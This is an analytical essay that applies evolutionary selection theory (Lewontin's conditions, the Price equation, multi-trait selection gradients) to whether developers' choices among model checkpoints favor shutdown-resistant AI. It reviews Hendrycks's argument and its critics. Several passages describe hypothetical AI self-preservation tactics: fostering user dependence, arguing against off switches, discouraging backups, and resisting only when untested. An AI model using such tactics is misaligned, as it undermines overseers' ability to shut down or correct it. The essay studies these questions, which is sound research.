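# Does selection across model generations favor self-preserving AI?

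## Selection theory applied to successive AI models

Companies develop large language models in generations. They release some versions, build on some and drop the rest, and the versions they build on shape later models. Selection theory, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how a population's average traits change depending on which members leave descendants. It covers anything that varies and passes on its traits, including things without genes, such as language models.

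A self-preserving disposition is a tendency, in certain circumstances, to act so as to avoid shutdown, replacement or modification, whatever the cause. This definition doesn't assume that a model fears or wants anything. Researchers measure the disposition as shutdown resistance, which is how often a model in a test interferes with its own shutdown or argues against it. Selection theory can help determine whether developers' choices make the disposition more common across model generations, less common, or neither.

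### How one model leads to the next

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it written by humans. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on example answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people, from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human ratings. Throughout training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, test them, and pick one to release or train further.

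Sometimes the next model starts from a checkpoint of an earlier model. Often, though, a new generation starts with random weights and a fresh pretraining run, so anything it inherits comes by another route. The older model may have written or filtered some of its training data. The developer may also reuse a reward model, a written specification of how the model should behave, or a training method. Carrying forward a checkpoint, dataset or method means using it to make the next generation. Models that share descent by any of these routes form a lineage.

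Copying a model's weights passes on all of its traits, including dispositions that nobody has tested for, while a specification passes on only what is written in it, to the extent that training instils it.

### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test of whether something can evolve by selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), he reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). Lewontin deliberately kept the conditions loose and specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance counts. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if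 one divides faster.

Models vary because training runs differ in their random starting points, data and rewards, and checkpoints from a single run differ by stage. But selection can change a trait only if the candidates vary in that trait. If every candidate resists shutdown at the same rate, choosing among them cannot change that rate, however strict the selection.

A model's fitness is its contribution to later generations, which is different from its quality or popularity. A model with millions of users has zero fitness if its developer uses nothing from it in later models. An internal model unknown outside the company could have high fitness if it wrote much of its successor's training data. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, measures fitness by the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants, which is one workable choice.

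Heredity is the condition most open to doubt. Lewontin's own example of its absence comes from the origin of life, when, on the account he followed, the earliest complex molecules formed without any information from the molecules already there. They varied, and some must have lasted longer than others, but they had no offspring that resembled them and so could not evolve by selection. A model trained from scratch, using nothing from its predecessors, would be in the same position. In practice something nearly always carries over, though it can be quite small. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, deliberately met Lewontin's conditions with agents that all ran on one model and inherited only a system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each task.

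Lewontin's 1970 version requires a correlation in fitness between parent and offspring. A 1985 version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the varying traits. An AI model may meet the second condition but not the first, behaving much like its parent but having low fitness because the developer now wants different traits. The 1985 wording therefore suits a question about dispositions better.

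The textbook AI Safety Book concludes that AI development is likely to meet all three conditions. That seems right, but we can infer from the conditions only that some trait will probably change, not which trait or in which direction.

They also leave open what survives. A running instance is a process on a server that executes the weights, and it ends when its job ends. The weights are a file that outlasts any instance and can sit in storage unused for years. A design is the architecture, data and training method a developer could use to make a similar model, and it can outlast the weights. Shutdown tests mostly concern instances, while selection across generations acts through the weights or parts of a design that the developer carries forward.

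Selection at one of these levels can oppose selection at another, as Lewontin showed with the red mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*. In a cell that contains both normal and mutant particles, the mutant ones displace the normal ones, but a fungus with only mutant particles dies. Similarly, instances of an AI model that avoid shutdown could run for longer, until the developer notices and abandons the design. The reverse is just as possible, since a model that stops whenever someone tells it to may be so convenient that its design spreads widely.

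### The Price equation

Around 1970 the theorist George Price found a formula that splits any change in an average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. The derivation takes only a few lines.

Suppose there are *n* candidate models, indexed by *i*. Let *z*ᵢ be the trait of model *i*, for instance the share of shutdown tests in which it interferes, and let *w*ᵢ be its fitness. Let *z*ᵢ′ be the average trait among the successors of model *i*, and let Δ*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ be the change from parent to successor. E( ) is the average over all *n* candidates, so *z̄* = E(*z*) and *w̄* = E(*w*). The covariance of fitness and trait is Cov(*w*, *z*) = E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*. It is positive when models with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness.

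Each candidate counts in the next generation in proportion to its fitness, so the next generation's average is

*z̄*′ = E(*wz*′) / *w̄*

Now replace *z*′ with *z* + Δ*z* and subtract the old average *z̄* from both sides:

Δ*z̄* = [E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*] / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The square bracket is the covariance, which gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

*The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (Okasha and Otsuka) uses this form. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) scales fitness so that its average is 1, which removes the divisor.

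The first part, the selection term, equals the selection differential, which is the fitness-weighted average trait of the models carried forward minus the average trait of all candidates. The second part, the transmission term, is the fitness-weighted average change in the trait from parent to successor. For AI models, it includes the effect of new data, a new reward model, or extra training against shutdown resistance. The two terms can have opposite signs, so a developer could keep picking the more resistant checkpoints and still end up with less resistant models if retraining removes more of the trait than selection adds.

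The equation has no separate term for heredity, so its role is easy to overlook. Suppose successors inherit nothing and all end up with the same trait value *z*\*, whatever their parents were like. The transmission term is then *z*\* minus the average among the models carried forward. Adding the selection term cancels that average, leaving Δ*z̄* = *z*\* − *z̄*. The choice among candidates has made no difference, even though the selection term may be large. A large selection differential is therefore weak evidence of a trend unless we also know how closely successors resemble their parents.

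Chance is another complication. A laboratory that carries forward one checkpoint out of ten will nearly always find some difference between the chosen one and the rest on any trait it measures. Gardner addresses this by defining fitness as an expected value, averaged over possible outcomes. Drift is the part of the change that this averaging removes, and it can be large with so few parents.

Discarded checkpoints have no successors, so their Δ*z* is undefined. This doesn't affect the Price equation, which multiplies their Δ*z* by a fitness of zero. But Okasha and Otsuka show that the missing value matters when one asks how the average would have changed without selection. They argue that the right value is the change that the discarded individual would have passed on if it had left offspring. Biologists can't observe that change, but an AI developer sometimes could, by taking the rejected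 checkpoint out of storage and giving it the same further training as the one that was kept.

They also find that the contributions of selection and transmission are additive only when fitness and Δ*z* don't covary. At an AI company the two may well covary, since the checkpoint that will be released is likely to get the most safety training.

Critics have compared the Price equation to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but considers it useful because it defines selection in a fully general way. Okasha and Otsuka add that neither of its terms has a causal meaning without a causal model. For AI models, the equation is mostly useful for bookkeeping, because anyone who uses it to describe a trend must say whether the trend comes from choosing among models or from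 retraining them.

### Several traits at once

Developers don't choose on one trait. They look at coding ability, cost, safety tests and more, and these vary together. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold worked out how to handle this in 1983, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits them with turning selection on several traits into something that field biologists could measure. Their two relations are

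*S* = *Pβ*

*response* = *Gβ*

*S* lists the selection differential for each trait. *P* is the matrix of the traits' variances and covariances among the candidates. *β* lists the selection gradients, each of which is the effect of one trait on relative fitness, *w*/*w̄*, with the other measured traits held fixed. *G* is the equivalent of *P* for the inherited part of the traits, which is genetic in biology and for AI models would be whatever carries over through weights, data and methods. The response lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next.

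With just two traits, capability (*c*) and shutdown resistance (*r*), the second relation gives this for resistance:

*response*ᵣ = *G*ᵣᵣ*β*ᵣ + *G*ᵣ꜀*β*꜀

The first product is the effect of selection on resistance itself. The second is the correlated response, the change in resistance that selection on capability causes because the two traits vary together in what successors inherit. Even if resistance has no effect on which models a developer keeps (*β*ᵣ = 0), selection for capability will raise resistance if *G*ᵣ꜀ is positive and lower it if *G*ᵣ꜀ is negative, and the theory does not determine which sign *G*ᵣ꜀ has.

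A data set from the original work shows that a differential can mislead. Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2001) reproduces the analysis. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the population as a whole, with a differential of −0.06 standard deviations. Yet the gradient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58, meaning that a bigger thorax went with better survival among bugs alike in the other measurements.

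Wing size had a gradient of −0.74 and a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size, so it contributed about −0.53 to the thorax differential, nearly cancelling the direct effect of 0.58. The head and the scutellum (a plate on the back) contributed about another −0.12. Someone who measured only thoraxes would have concluded that a larger thorax was neutral or a slight handicap.

Someone who compares the shutdown resistance of kept and discarded checkpoints, and looks at nothing else, runs the same risk.

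AI development fits some of the method's assumptions poorly. The response formula leaves out any systematic change between parent and successor, so a round of safety training must be added as a separate term. Holsinger warns that projecting over many generations requires *G* to stay constant. A new architecture or training method could change it suddenly. Estimating the gradients also requires a large sample. Measuring four traits in 94 bugs gave some gradients with wide margins of error, and a developer may have only a handful of serious candidates. If capability and resistance were perfectly correlated, *β* could not be calculated, because no candidates would differ in one trait and match in the other.

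### Selection of a trait and selection for it

When two traits occur together, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to do better. Both definitions appear in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) and go back to Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984).

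The book's illustration is a child's toy that works as a sieve. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes it as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower toward the bottom, and balls of several sizes and colors on top. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the lowest level. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because their size let them through the holes.

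Luque objects that a sieve only removes things, whereas selection can work without removing anything, when one type multiplies faster. The objection is fair for AI models too, since a developer may take some training data from every earlier model but more from one. The distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* still holds, because Luque's alternative game preserves it.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini raised a harder challenge. They argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection was for. For example, hearts both pump blood and make thumping noises. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim that an experiment can test. An experimenter could stop a heart from pumping while it still thumps, or muffle a heart that still pumps, and see how the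 animal fares. This reply is convincing, and it is even stronger for AI models because they are far easier to alter than animals.

Even when humans choose which models to keep, a trait is selected for only if it causes a model to be kept, whatever the developer intended. A company might keep whichever checkpoint finishes the most long tasks. If the winner finished more because it writes better code, and it also happens to resist shutdown, there was selection for coding skill and only selection of resistance. If it finished more because it kept working after instructions to stop, there was selection for resistance, though nobody at the company wanted that. The selection differential could be identical in the two cases.

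The selection gradient might not distinguish the two cases either. Once the analysis includes the task score as a trait, the score fully accounts for the company's choice, and resistance gets a gradient of zero in both cases, even the one where resistance produced the score. Svensson describes this kind of causal chain, in which one trait affects fitness only through another, and notes that the standard regression does not capture it. A gradient can also reflect a trait that the analysis left out. Biologists get around this by changing the trait experimentally. Malte Andersson cut and glued the tail feathers of male widowbirds and found that longer tails increased their mating success. The equivalent for a model is to change its shutdown resistance, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the developer's procedure would still pick it.

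### Four explanations of a self-preserving model

If a model acts to avoid shutdown, there are four main possible reasons, and more than one may apply.

- Selection for the disposition. Resisting shutdown, replacement or modification caused earlier models to contribute more to later generations, and their successors inherited the tendency. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition favors self-preserving AI belongs here.
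- Correlated response to selection for capability. Developers kept the more capable models, and resistance rose with capability because successors inherit the two together.
- Inheritance from human text without selection. People write a great deal about staying alive, and about fictional machines that refuse to be switched off, so pretraining could instil the disposition in a first model before anyone had chosen between candidates.
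- Instrumental reasoning at run time. A model with a task to finish works out that it can't finish if someone shuts it down, and avoids shutdown for that reason, so the behavior should depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

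## Hendrycks's argument that competition favors self-preserving AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace speculation about machine evolution to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". They also quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned that if people program very capable AI systems incorrectly, natural selection will favor the ones that put their own survival first. Hendrycks (2023) turned such remarks into an argument with explicit premises in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

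### The premises

Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. He also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise hold it back. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and he expects their traits to include self-preservation, deception and power-seeking.

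In Hendrycks's technical sense, an agent behaves selfishly if it helps its own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Cooperation and altruism also evolve, but mostly among relatives or between parties that can repay each other, and Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between advanced AI systems and humans.

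Hendrycks argues that AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of agents. New models will resemble old ones, if only because developers reuse datasets and training environments, and some designs will spread more than others. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, his short version for general readers in Time, adds that fruit flies have evolved measurably in fewer than ten generations and that AI could change even faster.

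That is enough for some evolution to occur. But Hendrycks's argument requires only *some* resemblance between generations, and selection may have little effect on a disposition that retraining largely resets each time.

Hendrycks's account of competition begins with companies giving AI systems more and more decisions because the systems are cheaper and faster than people. At first, human overseers check the output carefully. After months without a correction they stop, and firms that keep checking fall behind firms that don't. Companies also loosen the rules their agents follow. An agent told to avoid getting *caught* breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it does better whenever an undetected offense would be to its advantage. Competitors then copy the more successful agent.

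As historical evidence, Hendrycks points out that AI systems have become less transparent. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and soon played well enough to beat Deep Blue easily, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models are even more opaque, and they have gained abilities that their developers didn't anticipate.

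This history supports the claim that developers will give up a safety property to get better performance. It is much weaker evidence about self-preservation, since neither chess program had any tendency to resist shutdown that competition could have strengthened. The loss of transparency looks like a side effect of selection for performance, but the chess example doesn't show whether shutdown resistance would be one too.

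### From staying in service to leaving copies

Hendrycks compares two hypothetical AIs, one that is simple to deactivate and one so tightly integrated into daily operations that turning it off would be a serious inconvenience. People are much more likely to turn off the first, which leaves the second to propagate. He suggests that an AI could make itself harder to turn off by arguing that an easy off switch makes it less reliable, or by making its operators rely on it for their wellbeing or basic needs. It might also win some protectors by pleading "please don't turn me off!", whether or not it feels anything.

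Hendrycks also writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. This is a mistake, because he defines fitness as the degree of propagation, which is different from survival. Nearly every phone has a copy of a calculator app, for example, even though the app closes as soon as its user asks.

In his appendix, Hendrycks concludes that selfishness doesn't always imply self-preservation. A worker bee that stings an intruder dies, but it protects relatives that carry much of the same genetic information. An agent may also do better by giving its resources to offspring than by keeping them. A model whose design spreads because it stops on request is much like the bee.

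A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *s* be the probability that a deployed model is still in service when its developer decides what to build on next. Let *b*₁ be its average contribution to later generations if it is still in service, and *b*₀ its average contribution if someone has already shut it down. Its expected fitness is

*w* = *sb*₁ + (1 − *s*)*b*₀

If resistance raises *s* by Δ*s* and changes nothing else, fitness rises by Δ*s*(*b*₁ − *b*₀). A dead animal has no further offspring, so *b*₀ is zero and the gain is Δ*s* × *b*₁. A model's weights remain in storage after shutdown, and its developer can copy them or reuse its training method as easily as before. If *b*₀ equals *b*₁, resisting shutdown adds nothing to fitness.

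Suppose, purely for illustration, that resistance raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 and that a model still in service contributes 10 units.

| Situation | Fitness without resistance | Fitness with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown ends all further copying (*b*₀ = 0) | 5 | 9 |
| Shutdown makes no difference to copying (*b*₀ = 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Shutdown reduces copying (*b*₀ = 6) | 8 | 9.6 |
| As in the row above, but the developer uses resistant models 30% less | 8 | 6.7 |

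In the third row, resisting shutdown is an advantage because shutdown harms the lineage. But the advantage is fragile, and it disappears if developers select against resistant models by more than a sixth.

Dependence could create the gap between *b*₁ and *b*₀. If a hospital has organized its scheduling around one model, the developer may continue that lineage and make the next version behave the same way. Because of switching costs, a customer whose prompts, tests and staff habits fit one model may stay with it even when a rival offers something better, and the customer's payments then help fund that model's successors. Emotional attachment could have the same effect if users protest loudly enough when a company withdraws a model they like.

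None of these yet favors resistance itself. Customers can come to depend on a model that always shuts down on request because it does good work. Resistance spreads this way only if it produces the dependence, for instance when a model talks its users out of keeping a backup or steers them toward arrangements that are hard to undo. Hendrycks sets this standard in the appendix, where he requires that a trait covary with the information individuals leave behind, and that it do so partly because of the trait's causal role. This is very close to Sober's selection *for* a trait. The story of the two AIs doesn't meet the standard, because it leaves open whether the second AI did anything to become entrenched.

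Dependence on a system can also leave it with fewer descendants. A firm that can't do without an old system may put off replacing it for years, so the system survives without anyone building on it.

Hendrycks's main example of evolution outside biology, the history of web browsers, fits the argument badly. Some websites required Internet Explorer, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it, so users depended on it and found it hard to switch. They abandoned it anyway, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Rivals copied the design that worked better, and being hard to remove didn't save Internet Explorer. This is a single case, however, and Microsoft created the obstacles to removal, whereas a capable AI agent might create more effective ones for itself.

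### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen read the paper soon after it appeared and couldn't see why Hendrycks found it so compelling. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why Hendrycks had not built one before reaching such extreme conclusions. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% at the time.

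Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that, at least early on, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some users may want ruthless agents, perhaps in finance, but most employers don't seek ruthless assistants. In the notation above, Cowen means that *b*₁ and *b*₀ depend on human preferences and that a model of AI evolution has to start with those preferences.

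This objection is strong, but it doesn't settle which traits selection will favor. Usefulness is the first trait on Hendrycks's own list of those that could help an AI spread, and the second is merely *appearing* useful. People who copy whatever pleases them will reward both.

The second assumption is that humans can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to work for it by tying the agent's reward to results. If the agent is neutral about risk, the principal can in theory tie the reward closely enough to results that the agent does exactly what the principal wants. A risk-averse agent will shirk somewhat but will often still do a fair amount of work. Cowen noted that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would itself be a form of selection.

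It is less clear how this would work for AI, because a contract must offer something the agent wants and the principal can withhold. Continued operation would motivate only an AI that already wants to keep operating, so a developer who relied on that reward would have a reason to prefer self-preserving models. Cowen's request is still a valid criticism of the 2023 paper, which makes its argument entirely in words. Others have since built formal models, including Harris, whose model covers AI systems that design their own descendants.

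### Darwinian spaces

In a reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They argue that this isn't enough to predict selfishness, because a process can meet these minimal conditions while having little else in common with evolution in the wild.

They take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* compares evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits, how far reproduction is limited to specialized parts such as egg and sperm cells, how smoothly fitness varies with small changes in traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations that score high on these measures are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while marginal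 cases score low on one or more. Marginal cases include slime molds, which have no clear division between reproductive and other cells; empires, which grow and shrink without clearly reproducing; and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without any source of new variation.

AI development differs from the paradigm case of natural selection in several ways. Digital copying makes almost no errors, so new variation comes mainly from designers' decisions. Designers can change a great deal at once, whereas organisms mostly evolve in small steps. Traits also pass between lineages when one company borrows another's ideas or builds on its openly released model. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way.

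That last inference is doubtful, because bacteria also swap genes across lineages, which can help a useful gene spread faster. If one developer's training method happened to produce shutdown resistance along with better performance, competitors who copied the method would spread both traits through the industry sooner than descent alone could.

Most of these dimensions affect how well selection can build up complex adaptations rather than which traits it favors. Direction by intelligent agents does determine which traits are favored, and Boudry and Friederich consider it the most important dimension. People guide both the changes to AI systems and the choice among the results. Boudry and Friederich argue that guiding the choice matters more, because an intelligent selector would decide what succeeds even if the changes were random.

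### The comparison with domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich judged AI to be clearly domesticated because people decided which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild against other language models.

Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI similarly and weed out systems that show signs of selfishness, deceit or a hunger for dominance. They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety, since some breeders have deliberately bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

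Their main objection is that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes selective breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he argues that it produces selfishness using examples from the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce.

Hendrycks's appendix already addresses this. He argues that humans are nominally in charge of AI development, but competition limits their choices. A developer that selects against selfish traits may end up with less competitive agents while someone else builds selfish ones. Once the systems are released, it may be too late to change them because people will depend on them, much as it is now too late to shut down the internet and redesign it for security. Because humans have so little freedom to choose, he sees no point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

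Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument here. If competition constrains a company, it pushes the company toward whatever customers, investors and regulators reward, which need not include resistance to shutdown. A business that pays for an AI agent presumably wants to be able to stop it. But their dog example mostly illustrates deliberate breeding, and Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without meaning to because they keep favoring certain animals. A developer that selects only for finished tasks could unintentionally select for shutdown resistance in the same way.

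Breeders also need to be able to see the trait they are selecting for or against. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI that understands how humans select might hide its selfishness. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is meant to explain. They add that for the process to count as Darwinian, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

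The first part of the reply is evidence against the claim that selection *creates* selfishness, but it doesn't rule out selection preserving or spreading it. A model might first acquire a self-preserving disposition from human writing, or resist shutdown because it has a task to finish. If developers then discard every model that resists in tests, the remaining models will include some that don't resist and some that resist only when they think nobody is testing them.

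*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and goes further. It describes AI as selected for usefulness and submissiveness, to the point of sycophancy, and concludes that we should not worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity. It warns instead that chatbots agree with users' unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs and make them more extreme.

The diagnosis is plausible, and Hendrycks also expects AI to tell users what they want to hear. The paper's reassurance is too strong. It cites Boudry and Friederich for the claim that nothing in AI's selection pressures or learning algorithms would produce a desire for control, but they explicitly set aside the argument that an AI would preserve itself as a means to its other goals. A model that is submissive toward users may still be hard to retire, because the users it has pleased may object.

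### What markets did to other technologies

Boudry and Friederich also ask whether competing companies could accidentally breed selfish AI. They look at two older technologies whose critics might have made the same prediction. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources in deaths per unit of energy, even counting the major accidents, although it was expected to become more dangerous as operators competed on cost.

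These cases refute the general claim that competition erodes safety, but they apply to shutdown resistance only if customers and regulators can see it. Unlike a plane crash, which is public and easy to recognize, shutdown resistance shows up only when somebody tries to shut a model down, and a customer may go years without trying.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. The first is that regulators can list every way a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for that. They answer that a wide range of uses also means a wide range of tests, none of which obviously favors selfishness. The second is that engineers understand deep learning systems far less well than aircraft. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, though they concede that some of the results were bad, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.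 The potato example supports Hendrycks a little, because it shows that an unwanted trait can come along with the traits a breeder selects, but it doesn't show that the unwanted trait will tend to be self-preservation.

### AI that escapes human supervision

Domesticated animals go feral when they regain control of their own reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could do something similar by copying itself without supervision, like a computer virus. This could happen through human error or because someone set it up on purpose. If the copies varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist being turned off. In the algebra above, *b*₀ falls to zero in this case, because a system that does its own copying makes no more copies once someone stops it. In *Why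 AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a later response to biologists and AI researchers who worry about this kind of evolution, Boudry again argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly if it escaped human control. A highly intelligent AI might plan its successors as deliberately as human engineers do, and they see no reason why it would rely on slow trial and error instead. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but it offers limited reassurance, because an AI could also plan successors that are harder to shut down.

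### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about words. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that whether breeding counts as natural selection is a verbal question. The meaning of "selfish" causes more confusion. They point out that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as cleverly manipulating breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, but that this adds nothing to the explanation that people find floppy ears cute. Hendrycks's definition has a similar problem. An AI that automates a job can count as selfish under it even if the AI has no idea what a human is, and so could an assistant that obeys every order and spreads because people like it. If "selfish" covers all of these, the claim that selection favors selfish AI is close to a truism and gives no indication of how an AI would respond to shutdown. Replacing "selfish" with the name of a specific behavior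 would resolve the ambiguity, but an experiment would not.

The remaining disagreements are empirical. Hendrycks expects competition to make developers tolerate or even reward traits such as shutdown resistance, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select against them. A company's records of which candidate models it kept and how the candidates performed on tests would provide evidence, especially if combined with experiments that directly alter a model's resistance. It is also unknown how often developers miss resistance that appears only outside tests. Researchers could measure dependence too, at least in principle, by comparing how much developers reuse from models that customers could easily replace and from models that they couldn't.

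## A laboratory choosing among checkpoints: a worked example

An imaginary laboratory trains a language model, saves checkpoints during training, and builds its next model from one of them. It wants the most capable checkpoint. In its shutdown tests, some checkpoints interfere with their own shutdown more often than others. The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. They show how strong one effect has to be to cancel another, and which facts about a real developer would change the result.

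### What developers say about choosing checkpoints

The simplest published procedure is in Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*, which explains how customers can train Gemini further on their own examples. A long tuning job saves about ten checkpoints, and the customer can pick the one that performed best before the model began to overfit, which means memorizing its training examples and doing worse on new ones. A customer who follows this advice selects only on performance, and so also keeps any shutdown resistance the chosen checkpoint has.

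OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of a developer's own practice. The company often tries many small training changes separately and then combines them in one candidate model. It tests the candidate on mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced staff talk to it. After safety tests, a small number of users try it, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

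In the spring of 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. A test that never affects which model a developer keeps adds nothing to the selection gradient. OpenAI later committed to treating behavior problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI has since described checks at earlier stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes an approach in which the company tests a model's alignment when deploying it internally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that can stop a run partway is selecting among partly trained models as well as finished ones.

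Anthropic also saves snapshots throughout training. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the evaluation results come from the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise. Calculating a selection differential also requires results for the candidates that the company didn't keep. Developers sometimes have such results. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the final release candidate and several snapshots from different points in training, including versions without harmlessness training. The forum post *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It argues that testing the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developer.

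Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but planned to use its findings about the model when releasing later ones. In the calculations that follow, fitness depends only on which models the laboratory builds on, not on which it releases.

### Keeping the most resistant checkpoint

The laboratory has four checkpoints and keeps the fourth because it is the most capable. It then retrains that checkpoint, partly to reduce its shutdown resistance.

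| Checkpoint | Resistance, % of tests (*z*) | Fitness (*w*) | Successor's resistance, % (*z*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 0.25 | 5 |

The covariance of fitness and resistance is 12/4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Dividing by the average fitness gives the selection term of the Price equation, and the transmission term follows in the same way:

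selection = 1.5 / 0.25 = +6

transmission = (−7/4) / 0.25 = −7

Δ*z̄* = 6 − 7 = −1

The laboratory kept the most resistant of its four checkpoints and still ended up with a model that resists less than the old average. Selection favored resistance even though resistance fell, so it would be wrong to predict a rise from the choice alone or to infer selection against resistance from the averages alone.

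The result depends on the retraining, and the table doesn't show what retraining would have done to the other three checkpoints. Here are two possibilities, both of which take the fourth checkpoint from 12% to 5%.

| Effect of retraining | From 2% | From 4% | From 6% | From 12% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets every model to 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Removes seven-twelfths of the resistance | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

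If retraining sets every model to 5%, the choice of checkpoint made no difference. If it removes a fixed share of the resistance, a random choice would have led to 2.5% on average, so keeping the fourth checkpoint doubled the next model's resistance. The Price equation gives +6 and −7 in both cases. The laboratory could tell which case applies by retraining the three rejected checkpoints in the same way, the comparison that Okasha and Otsuka's analysis requires.

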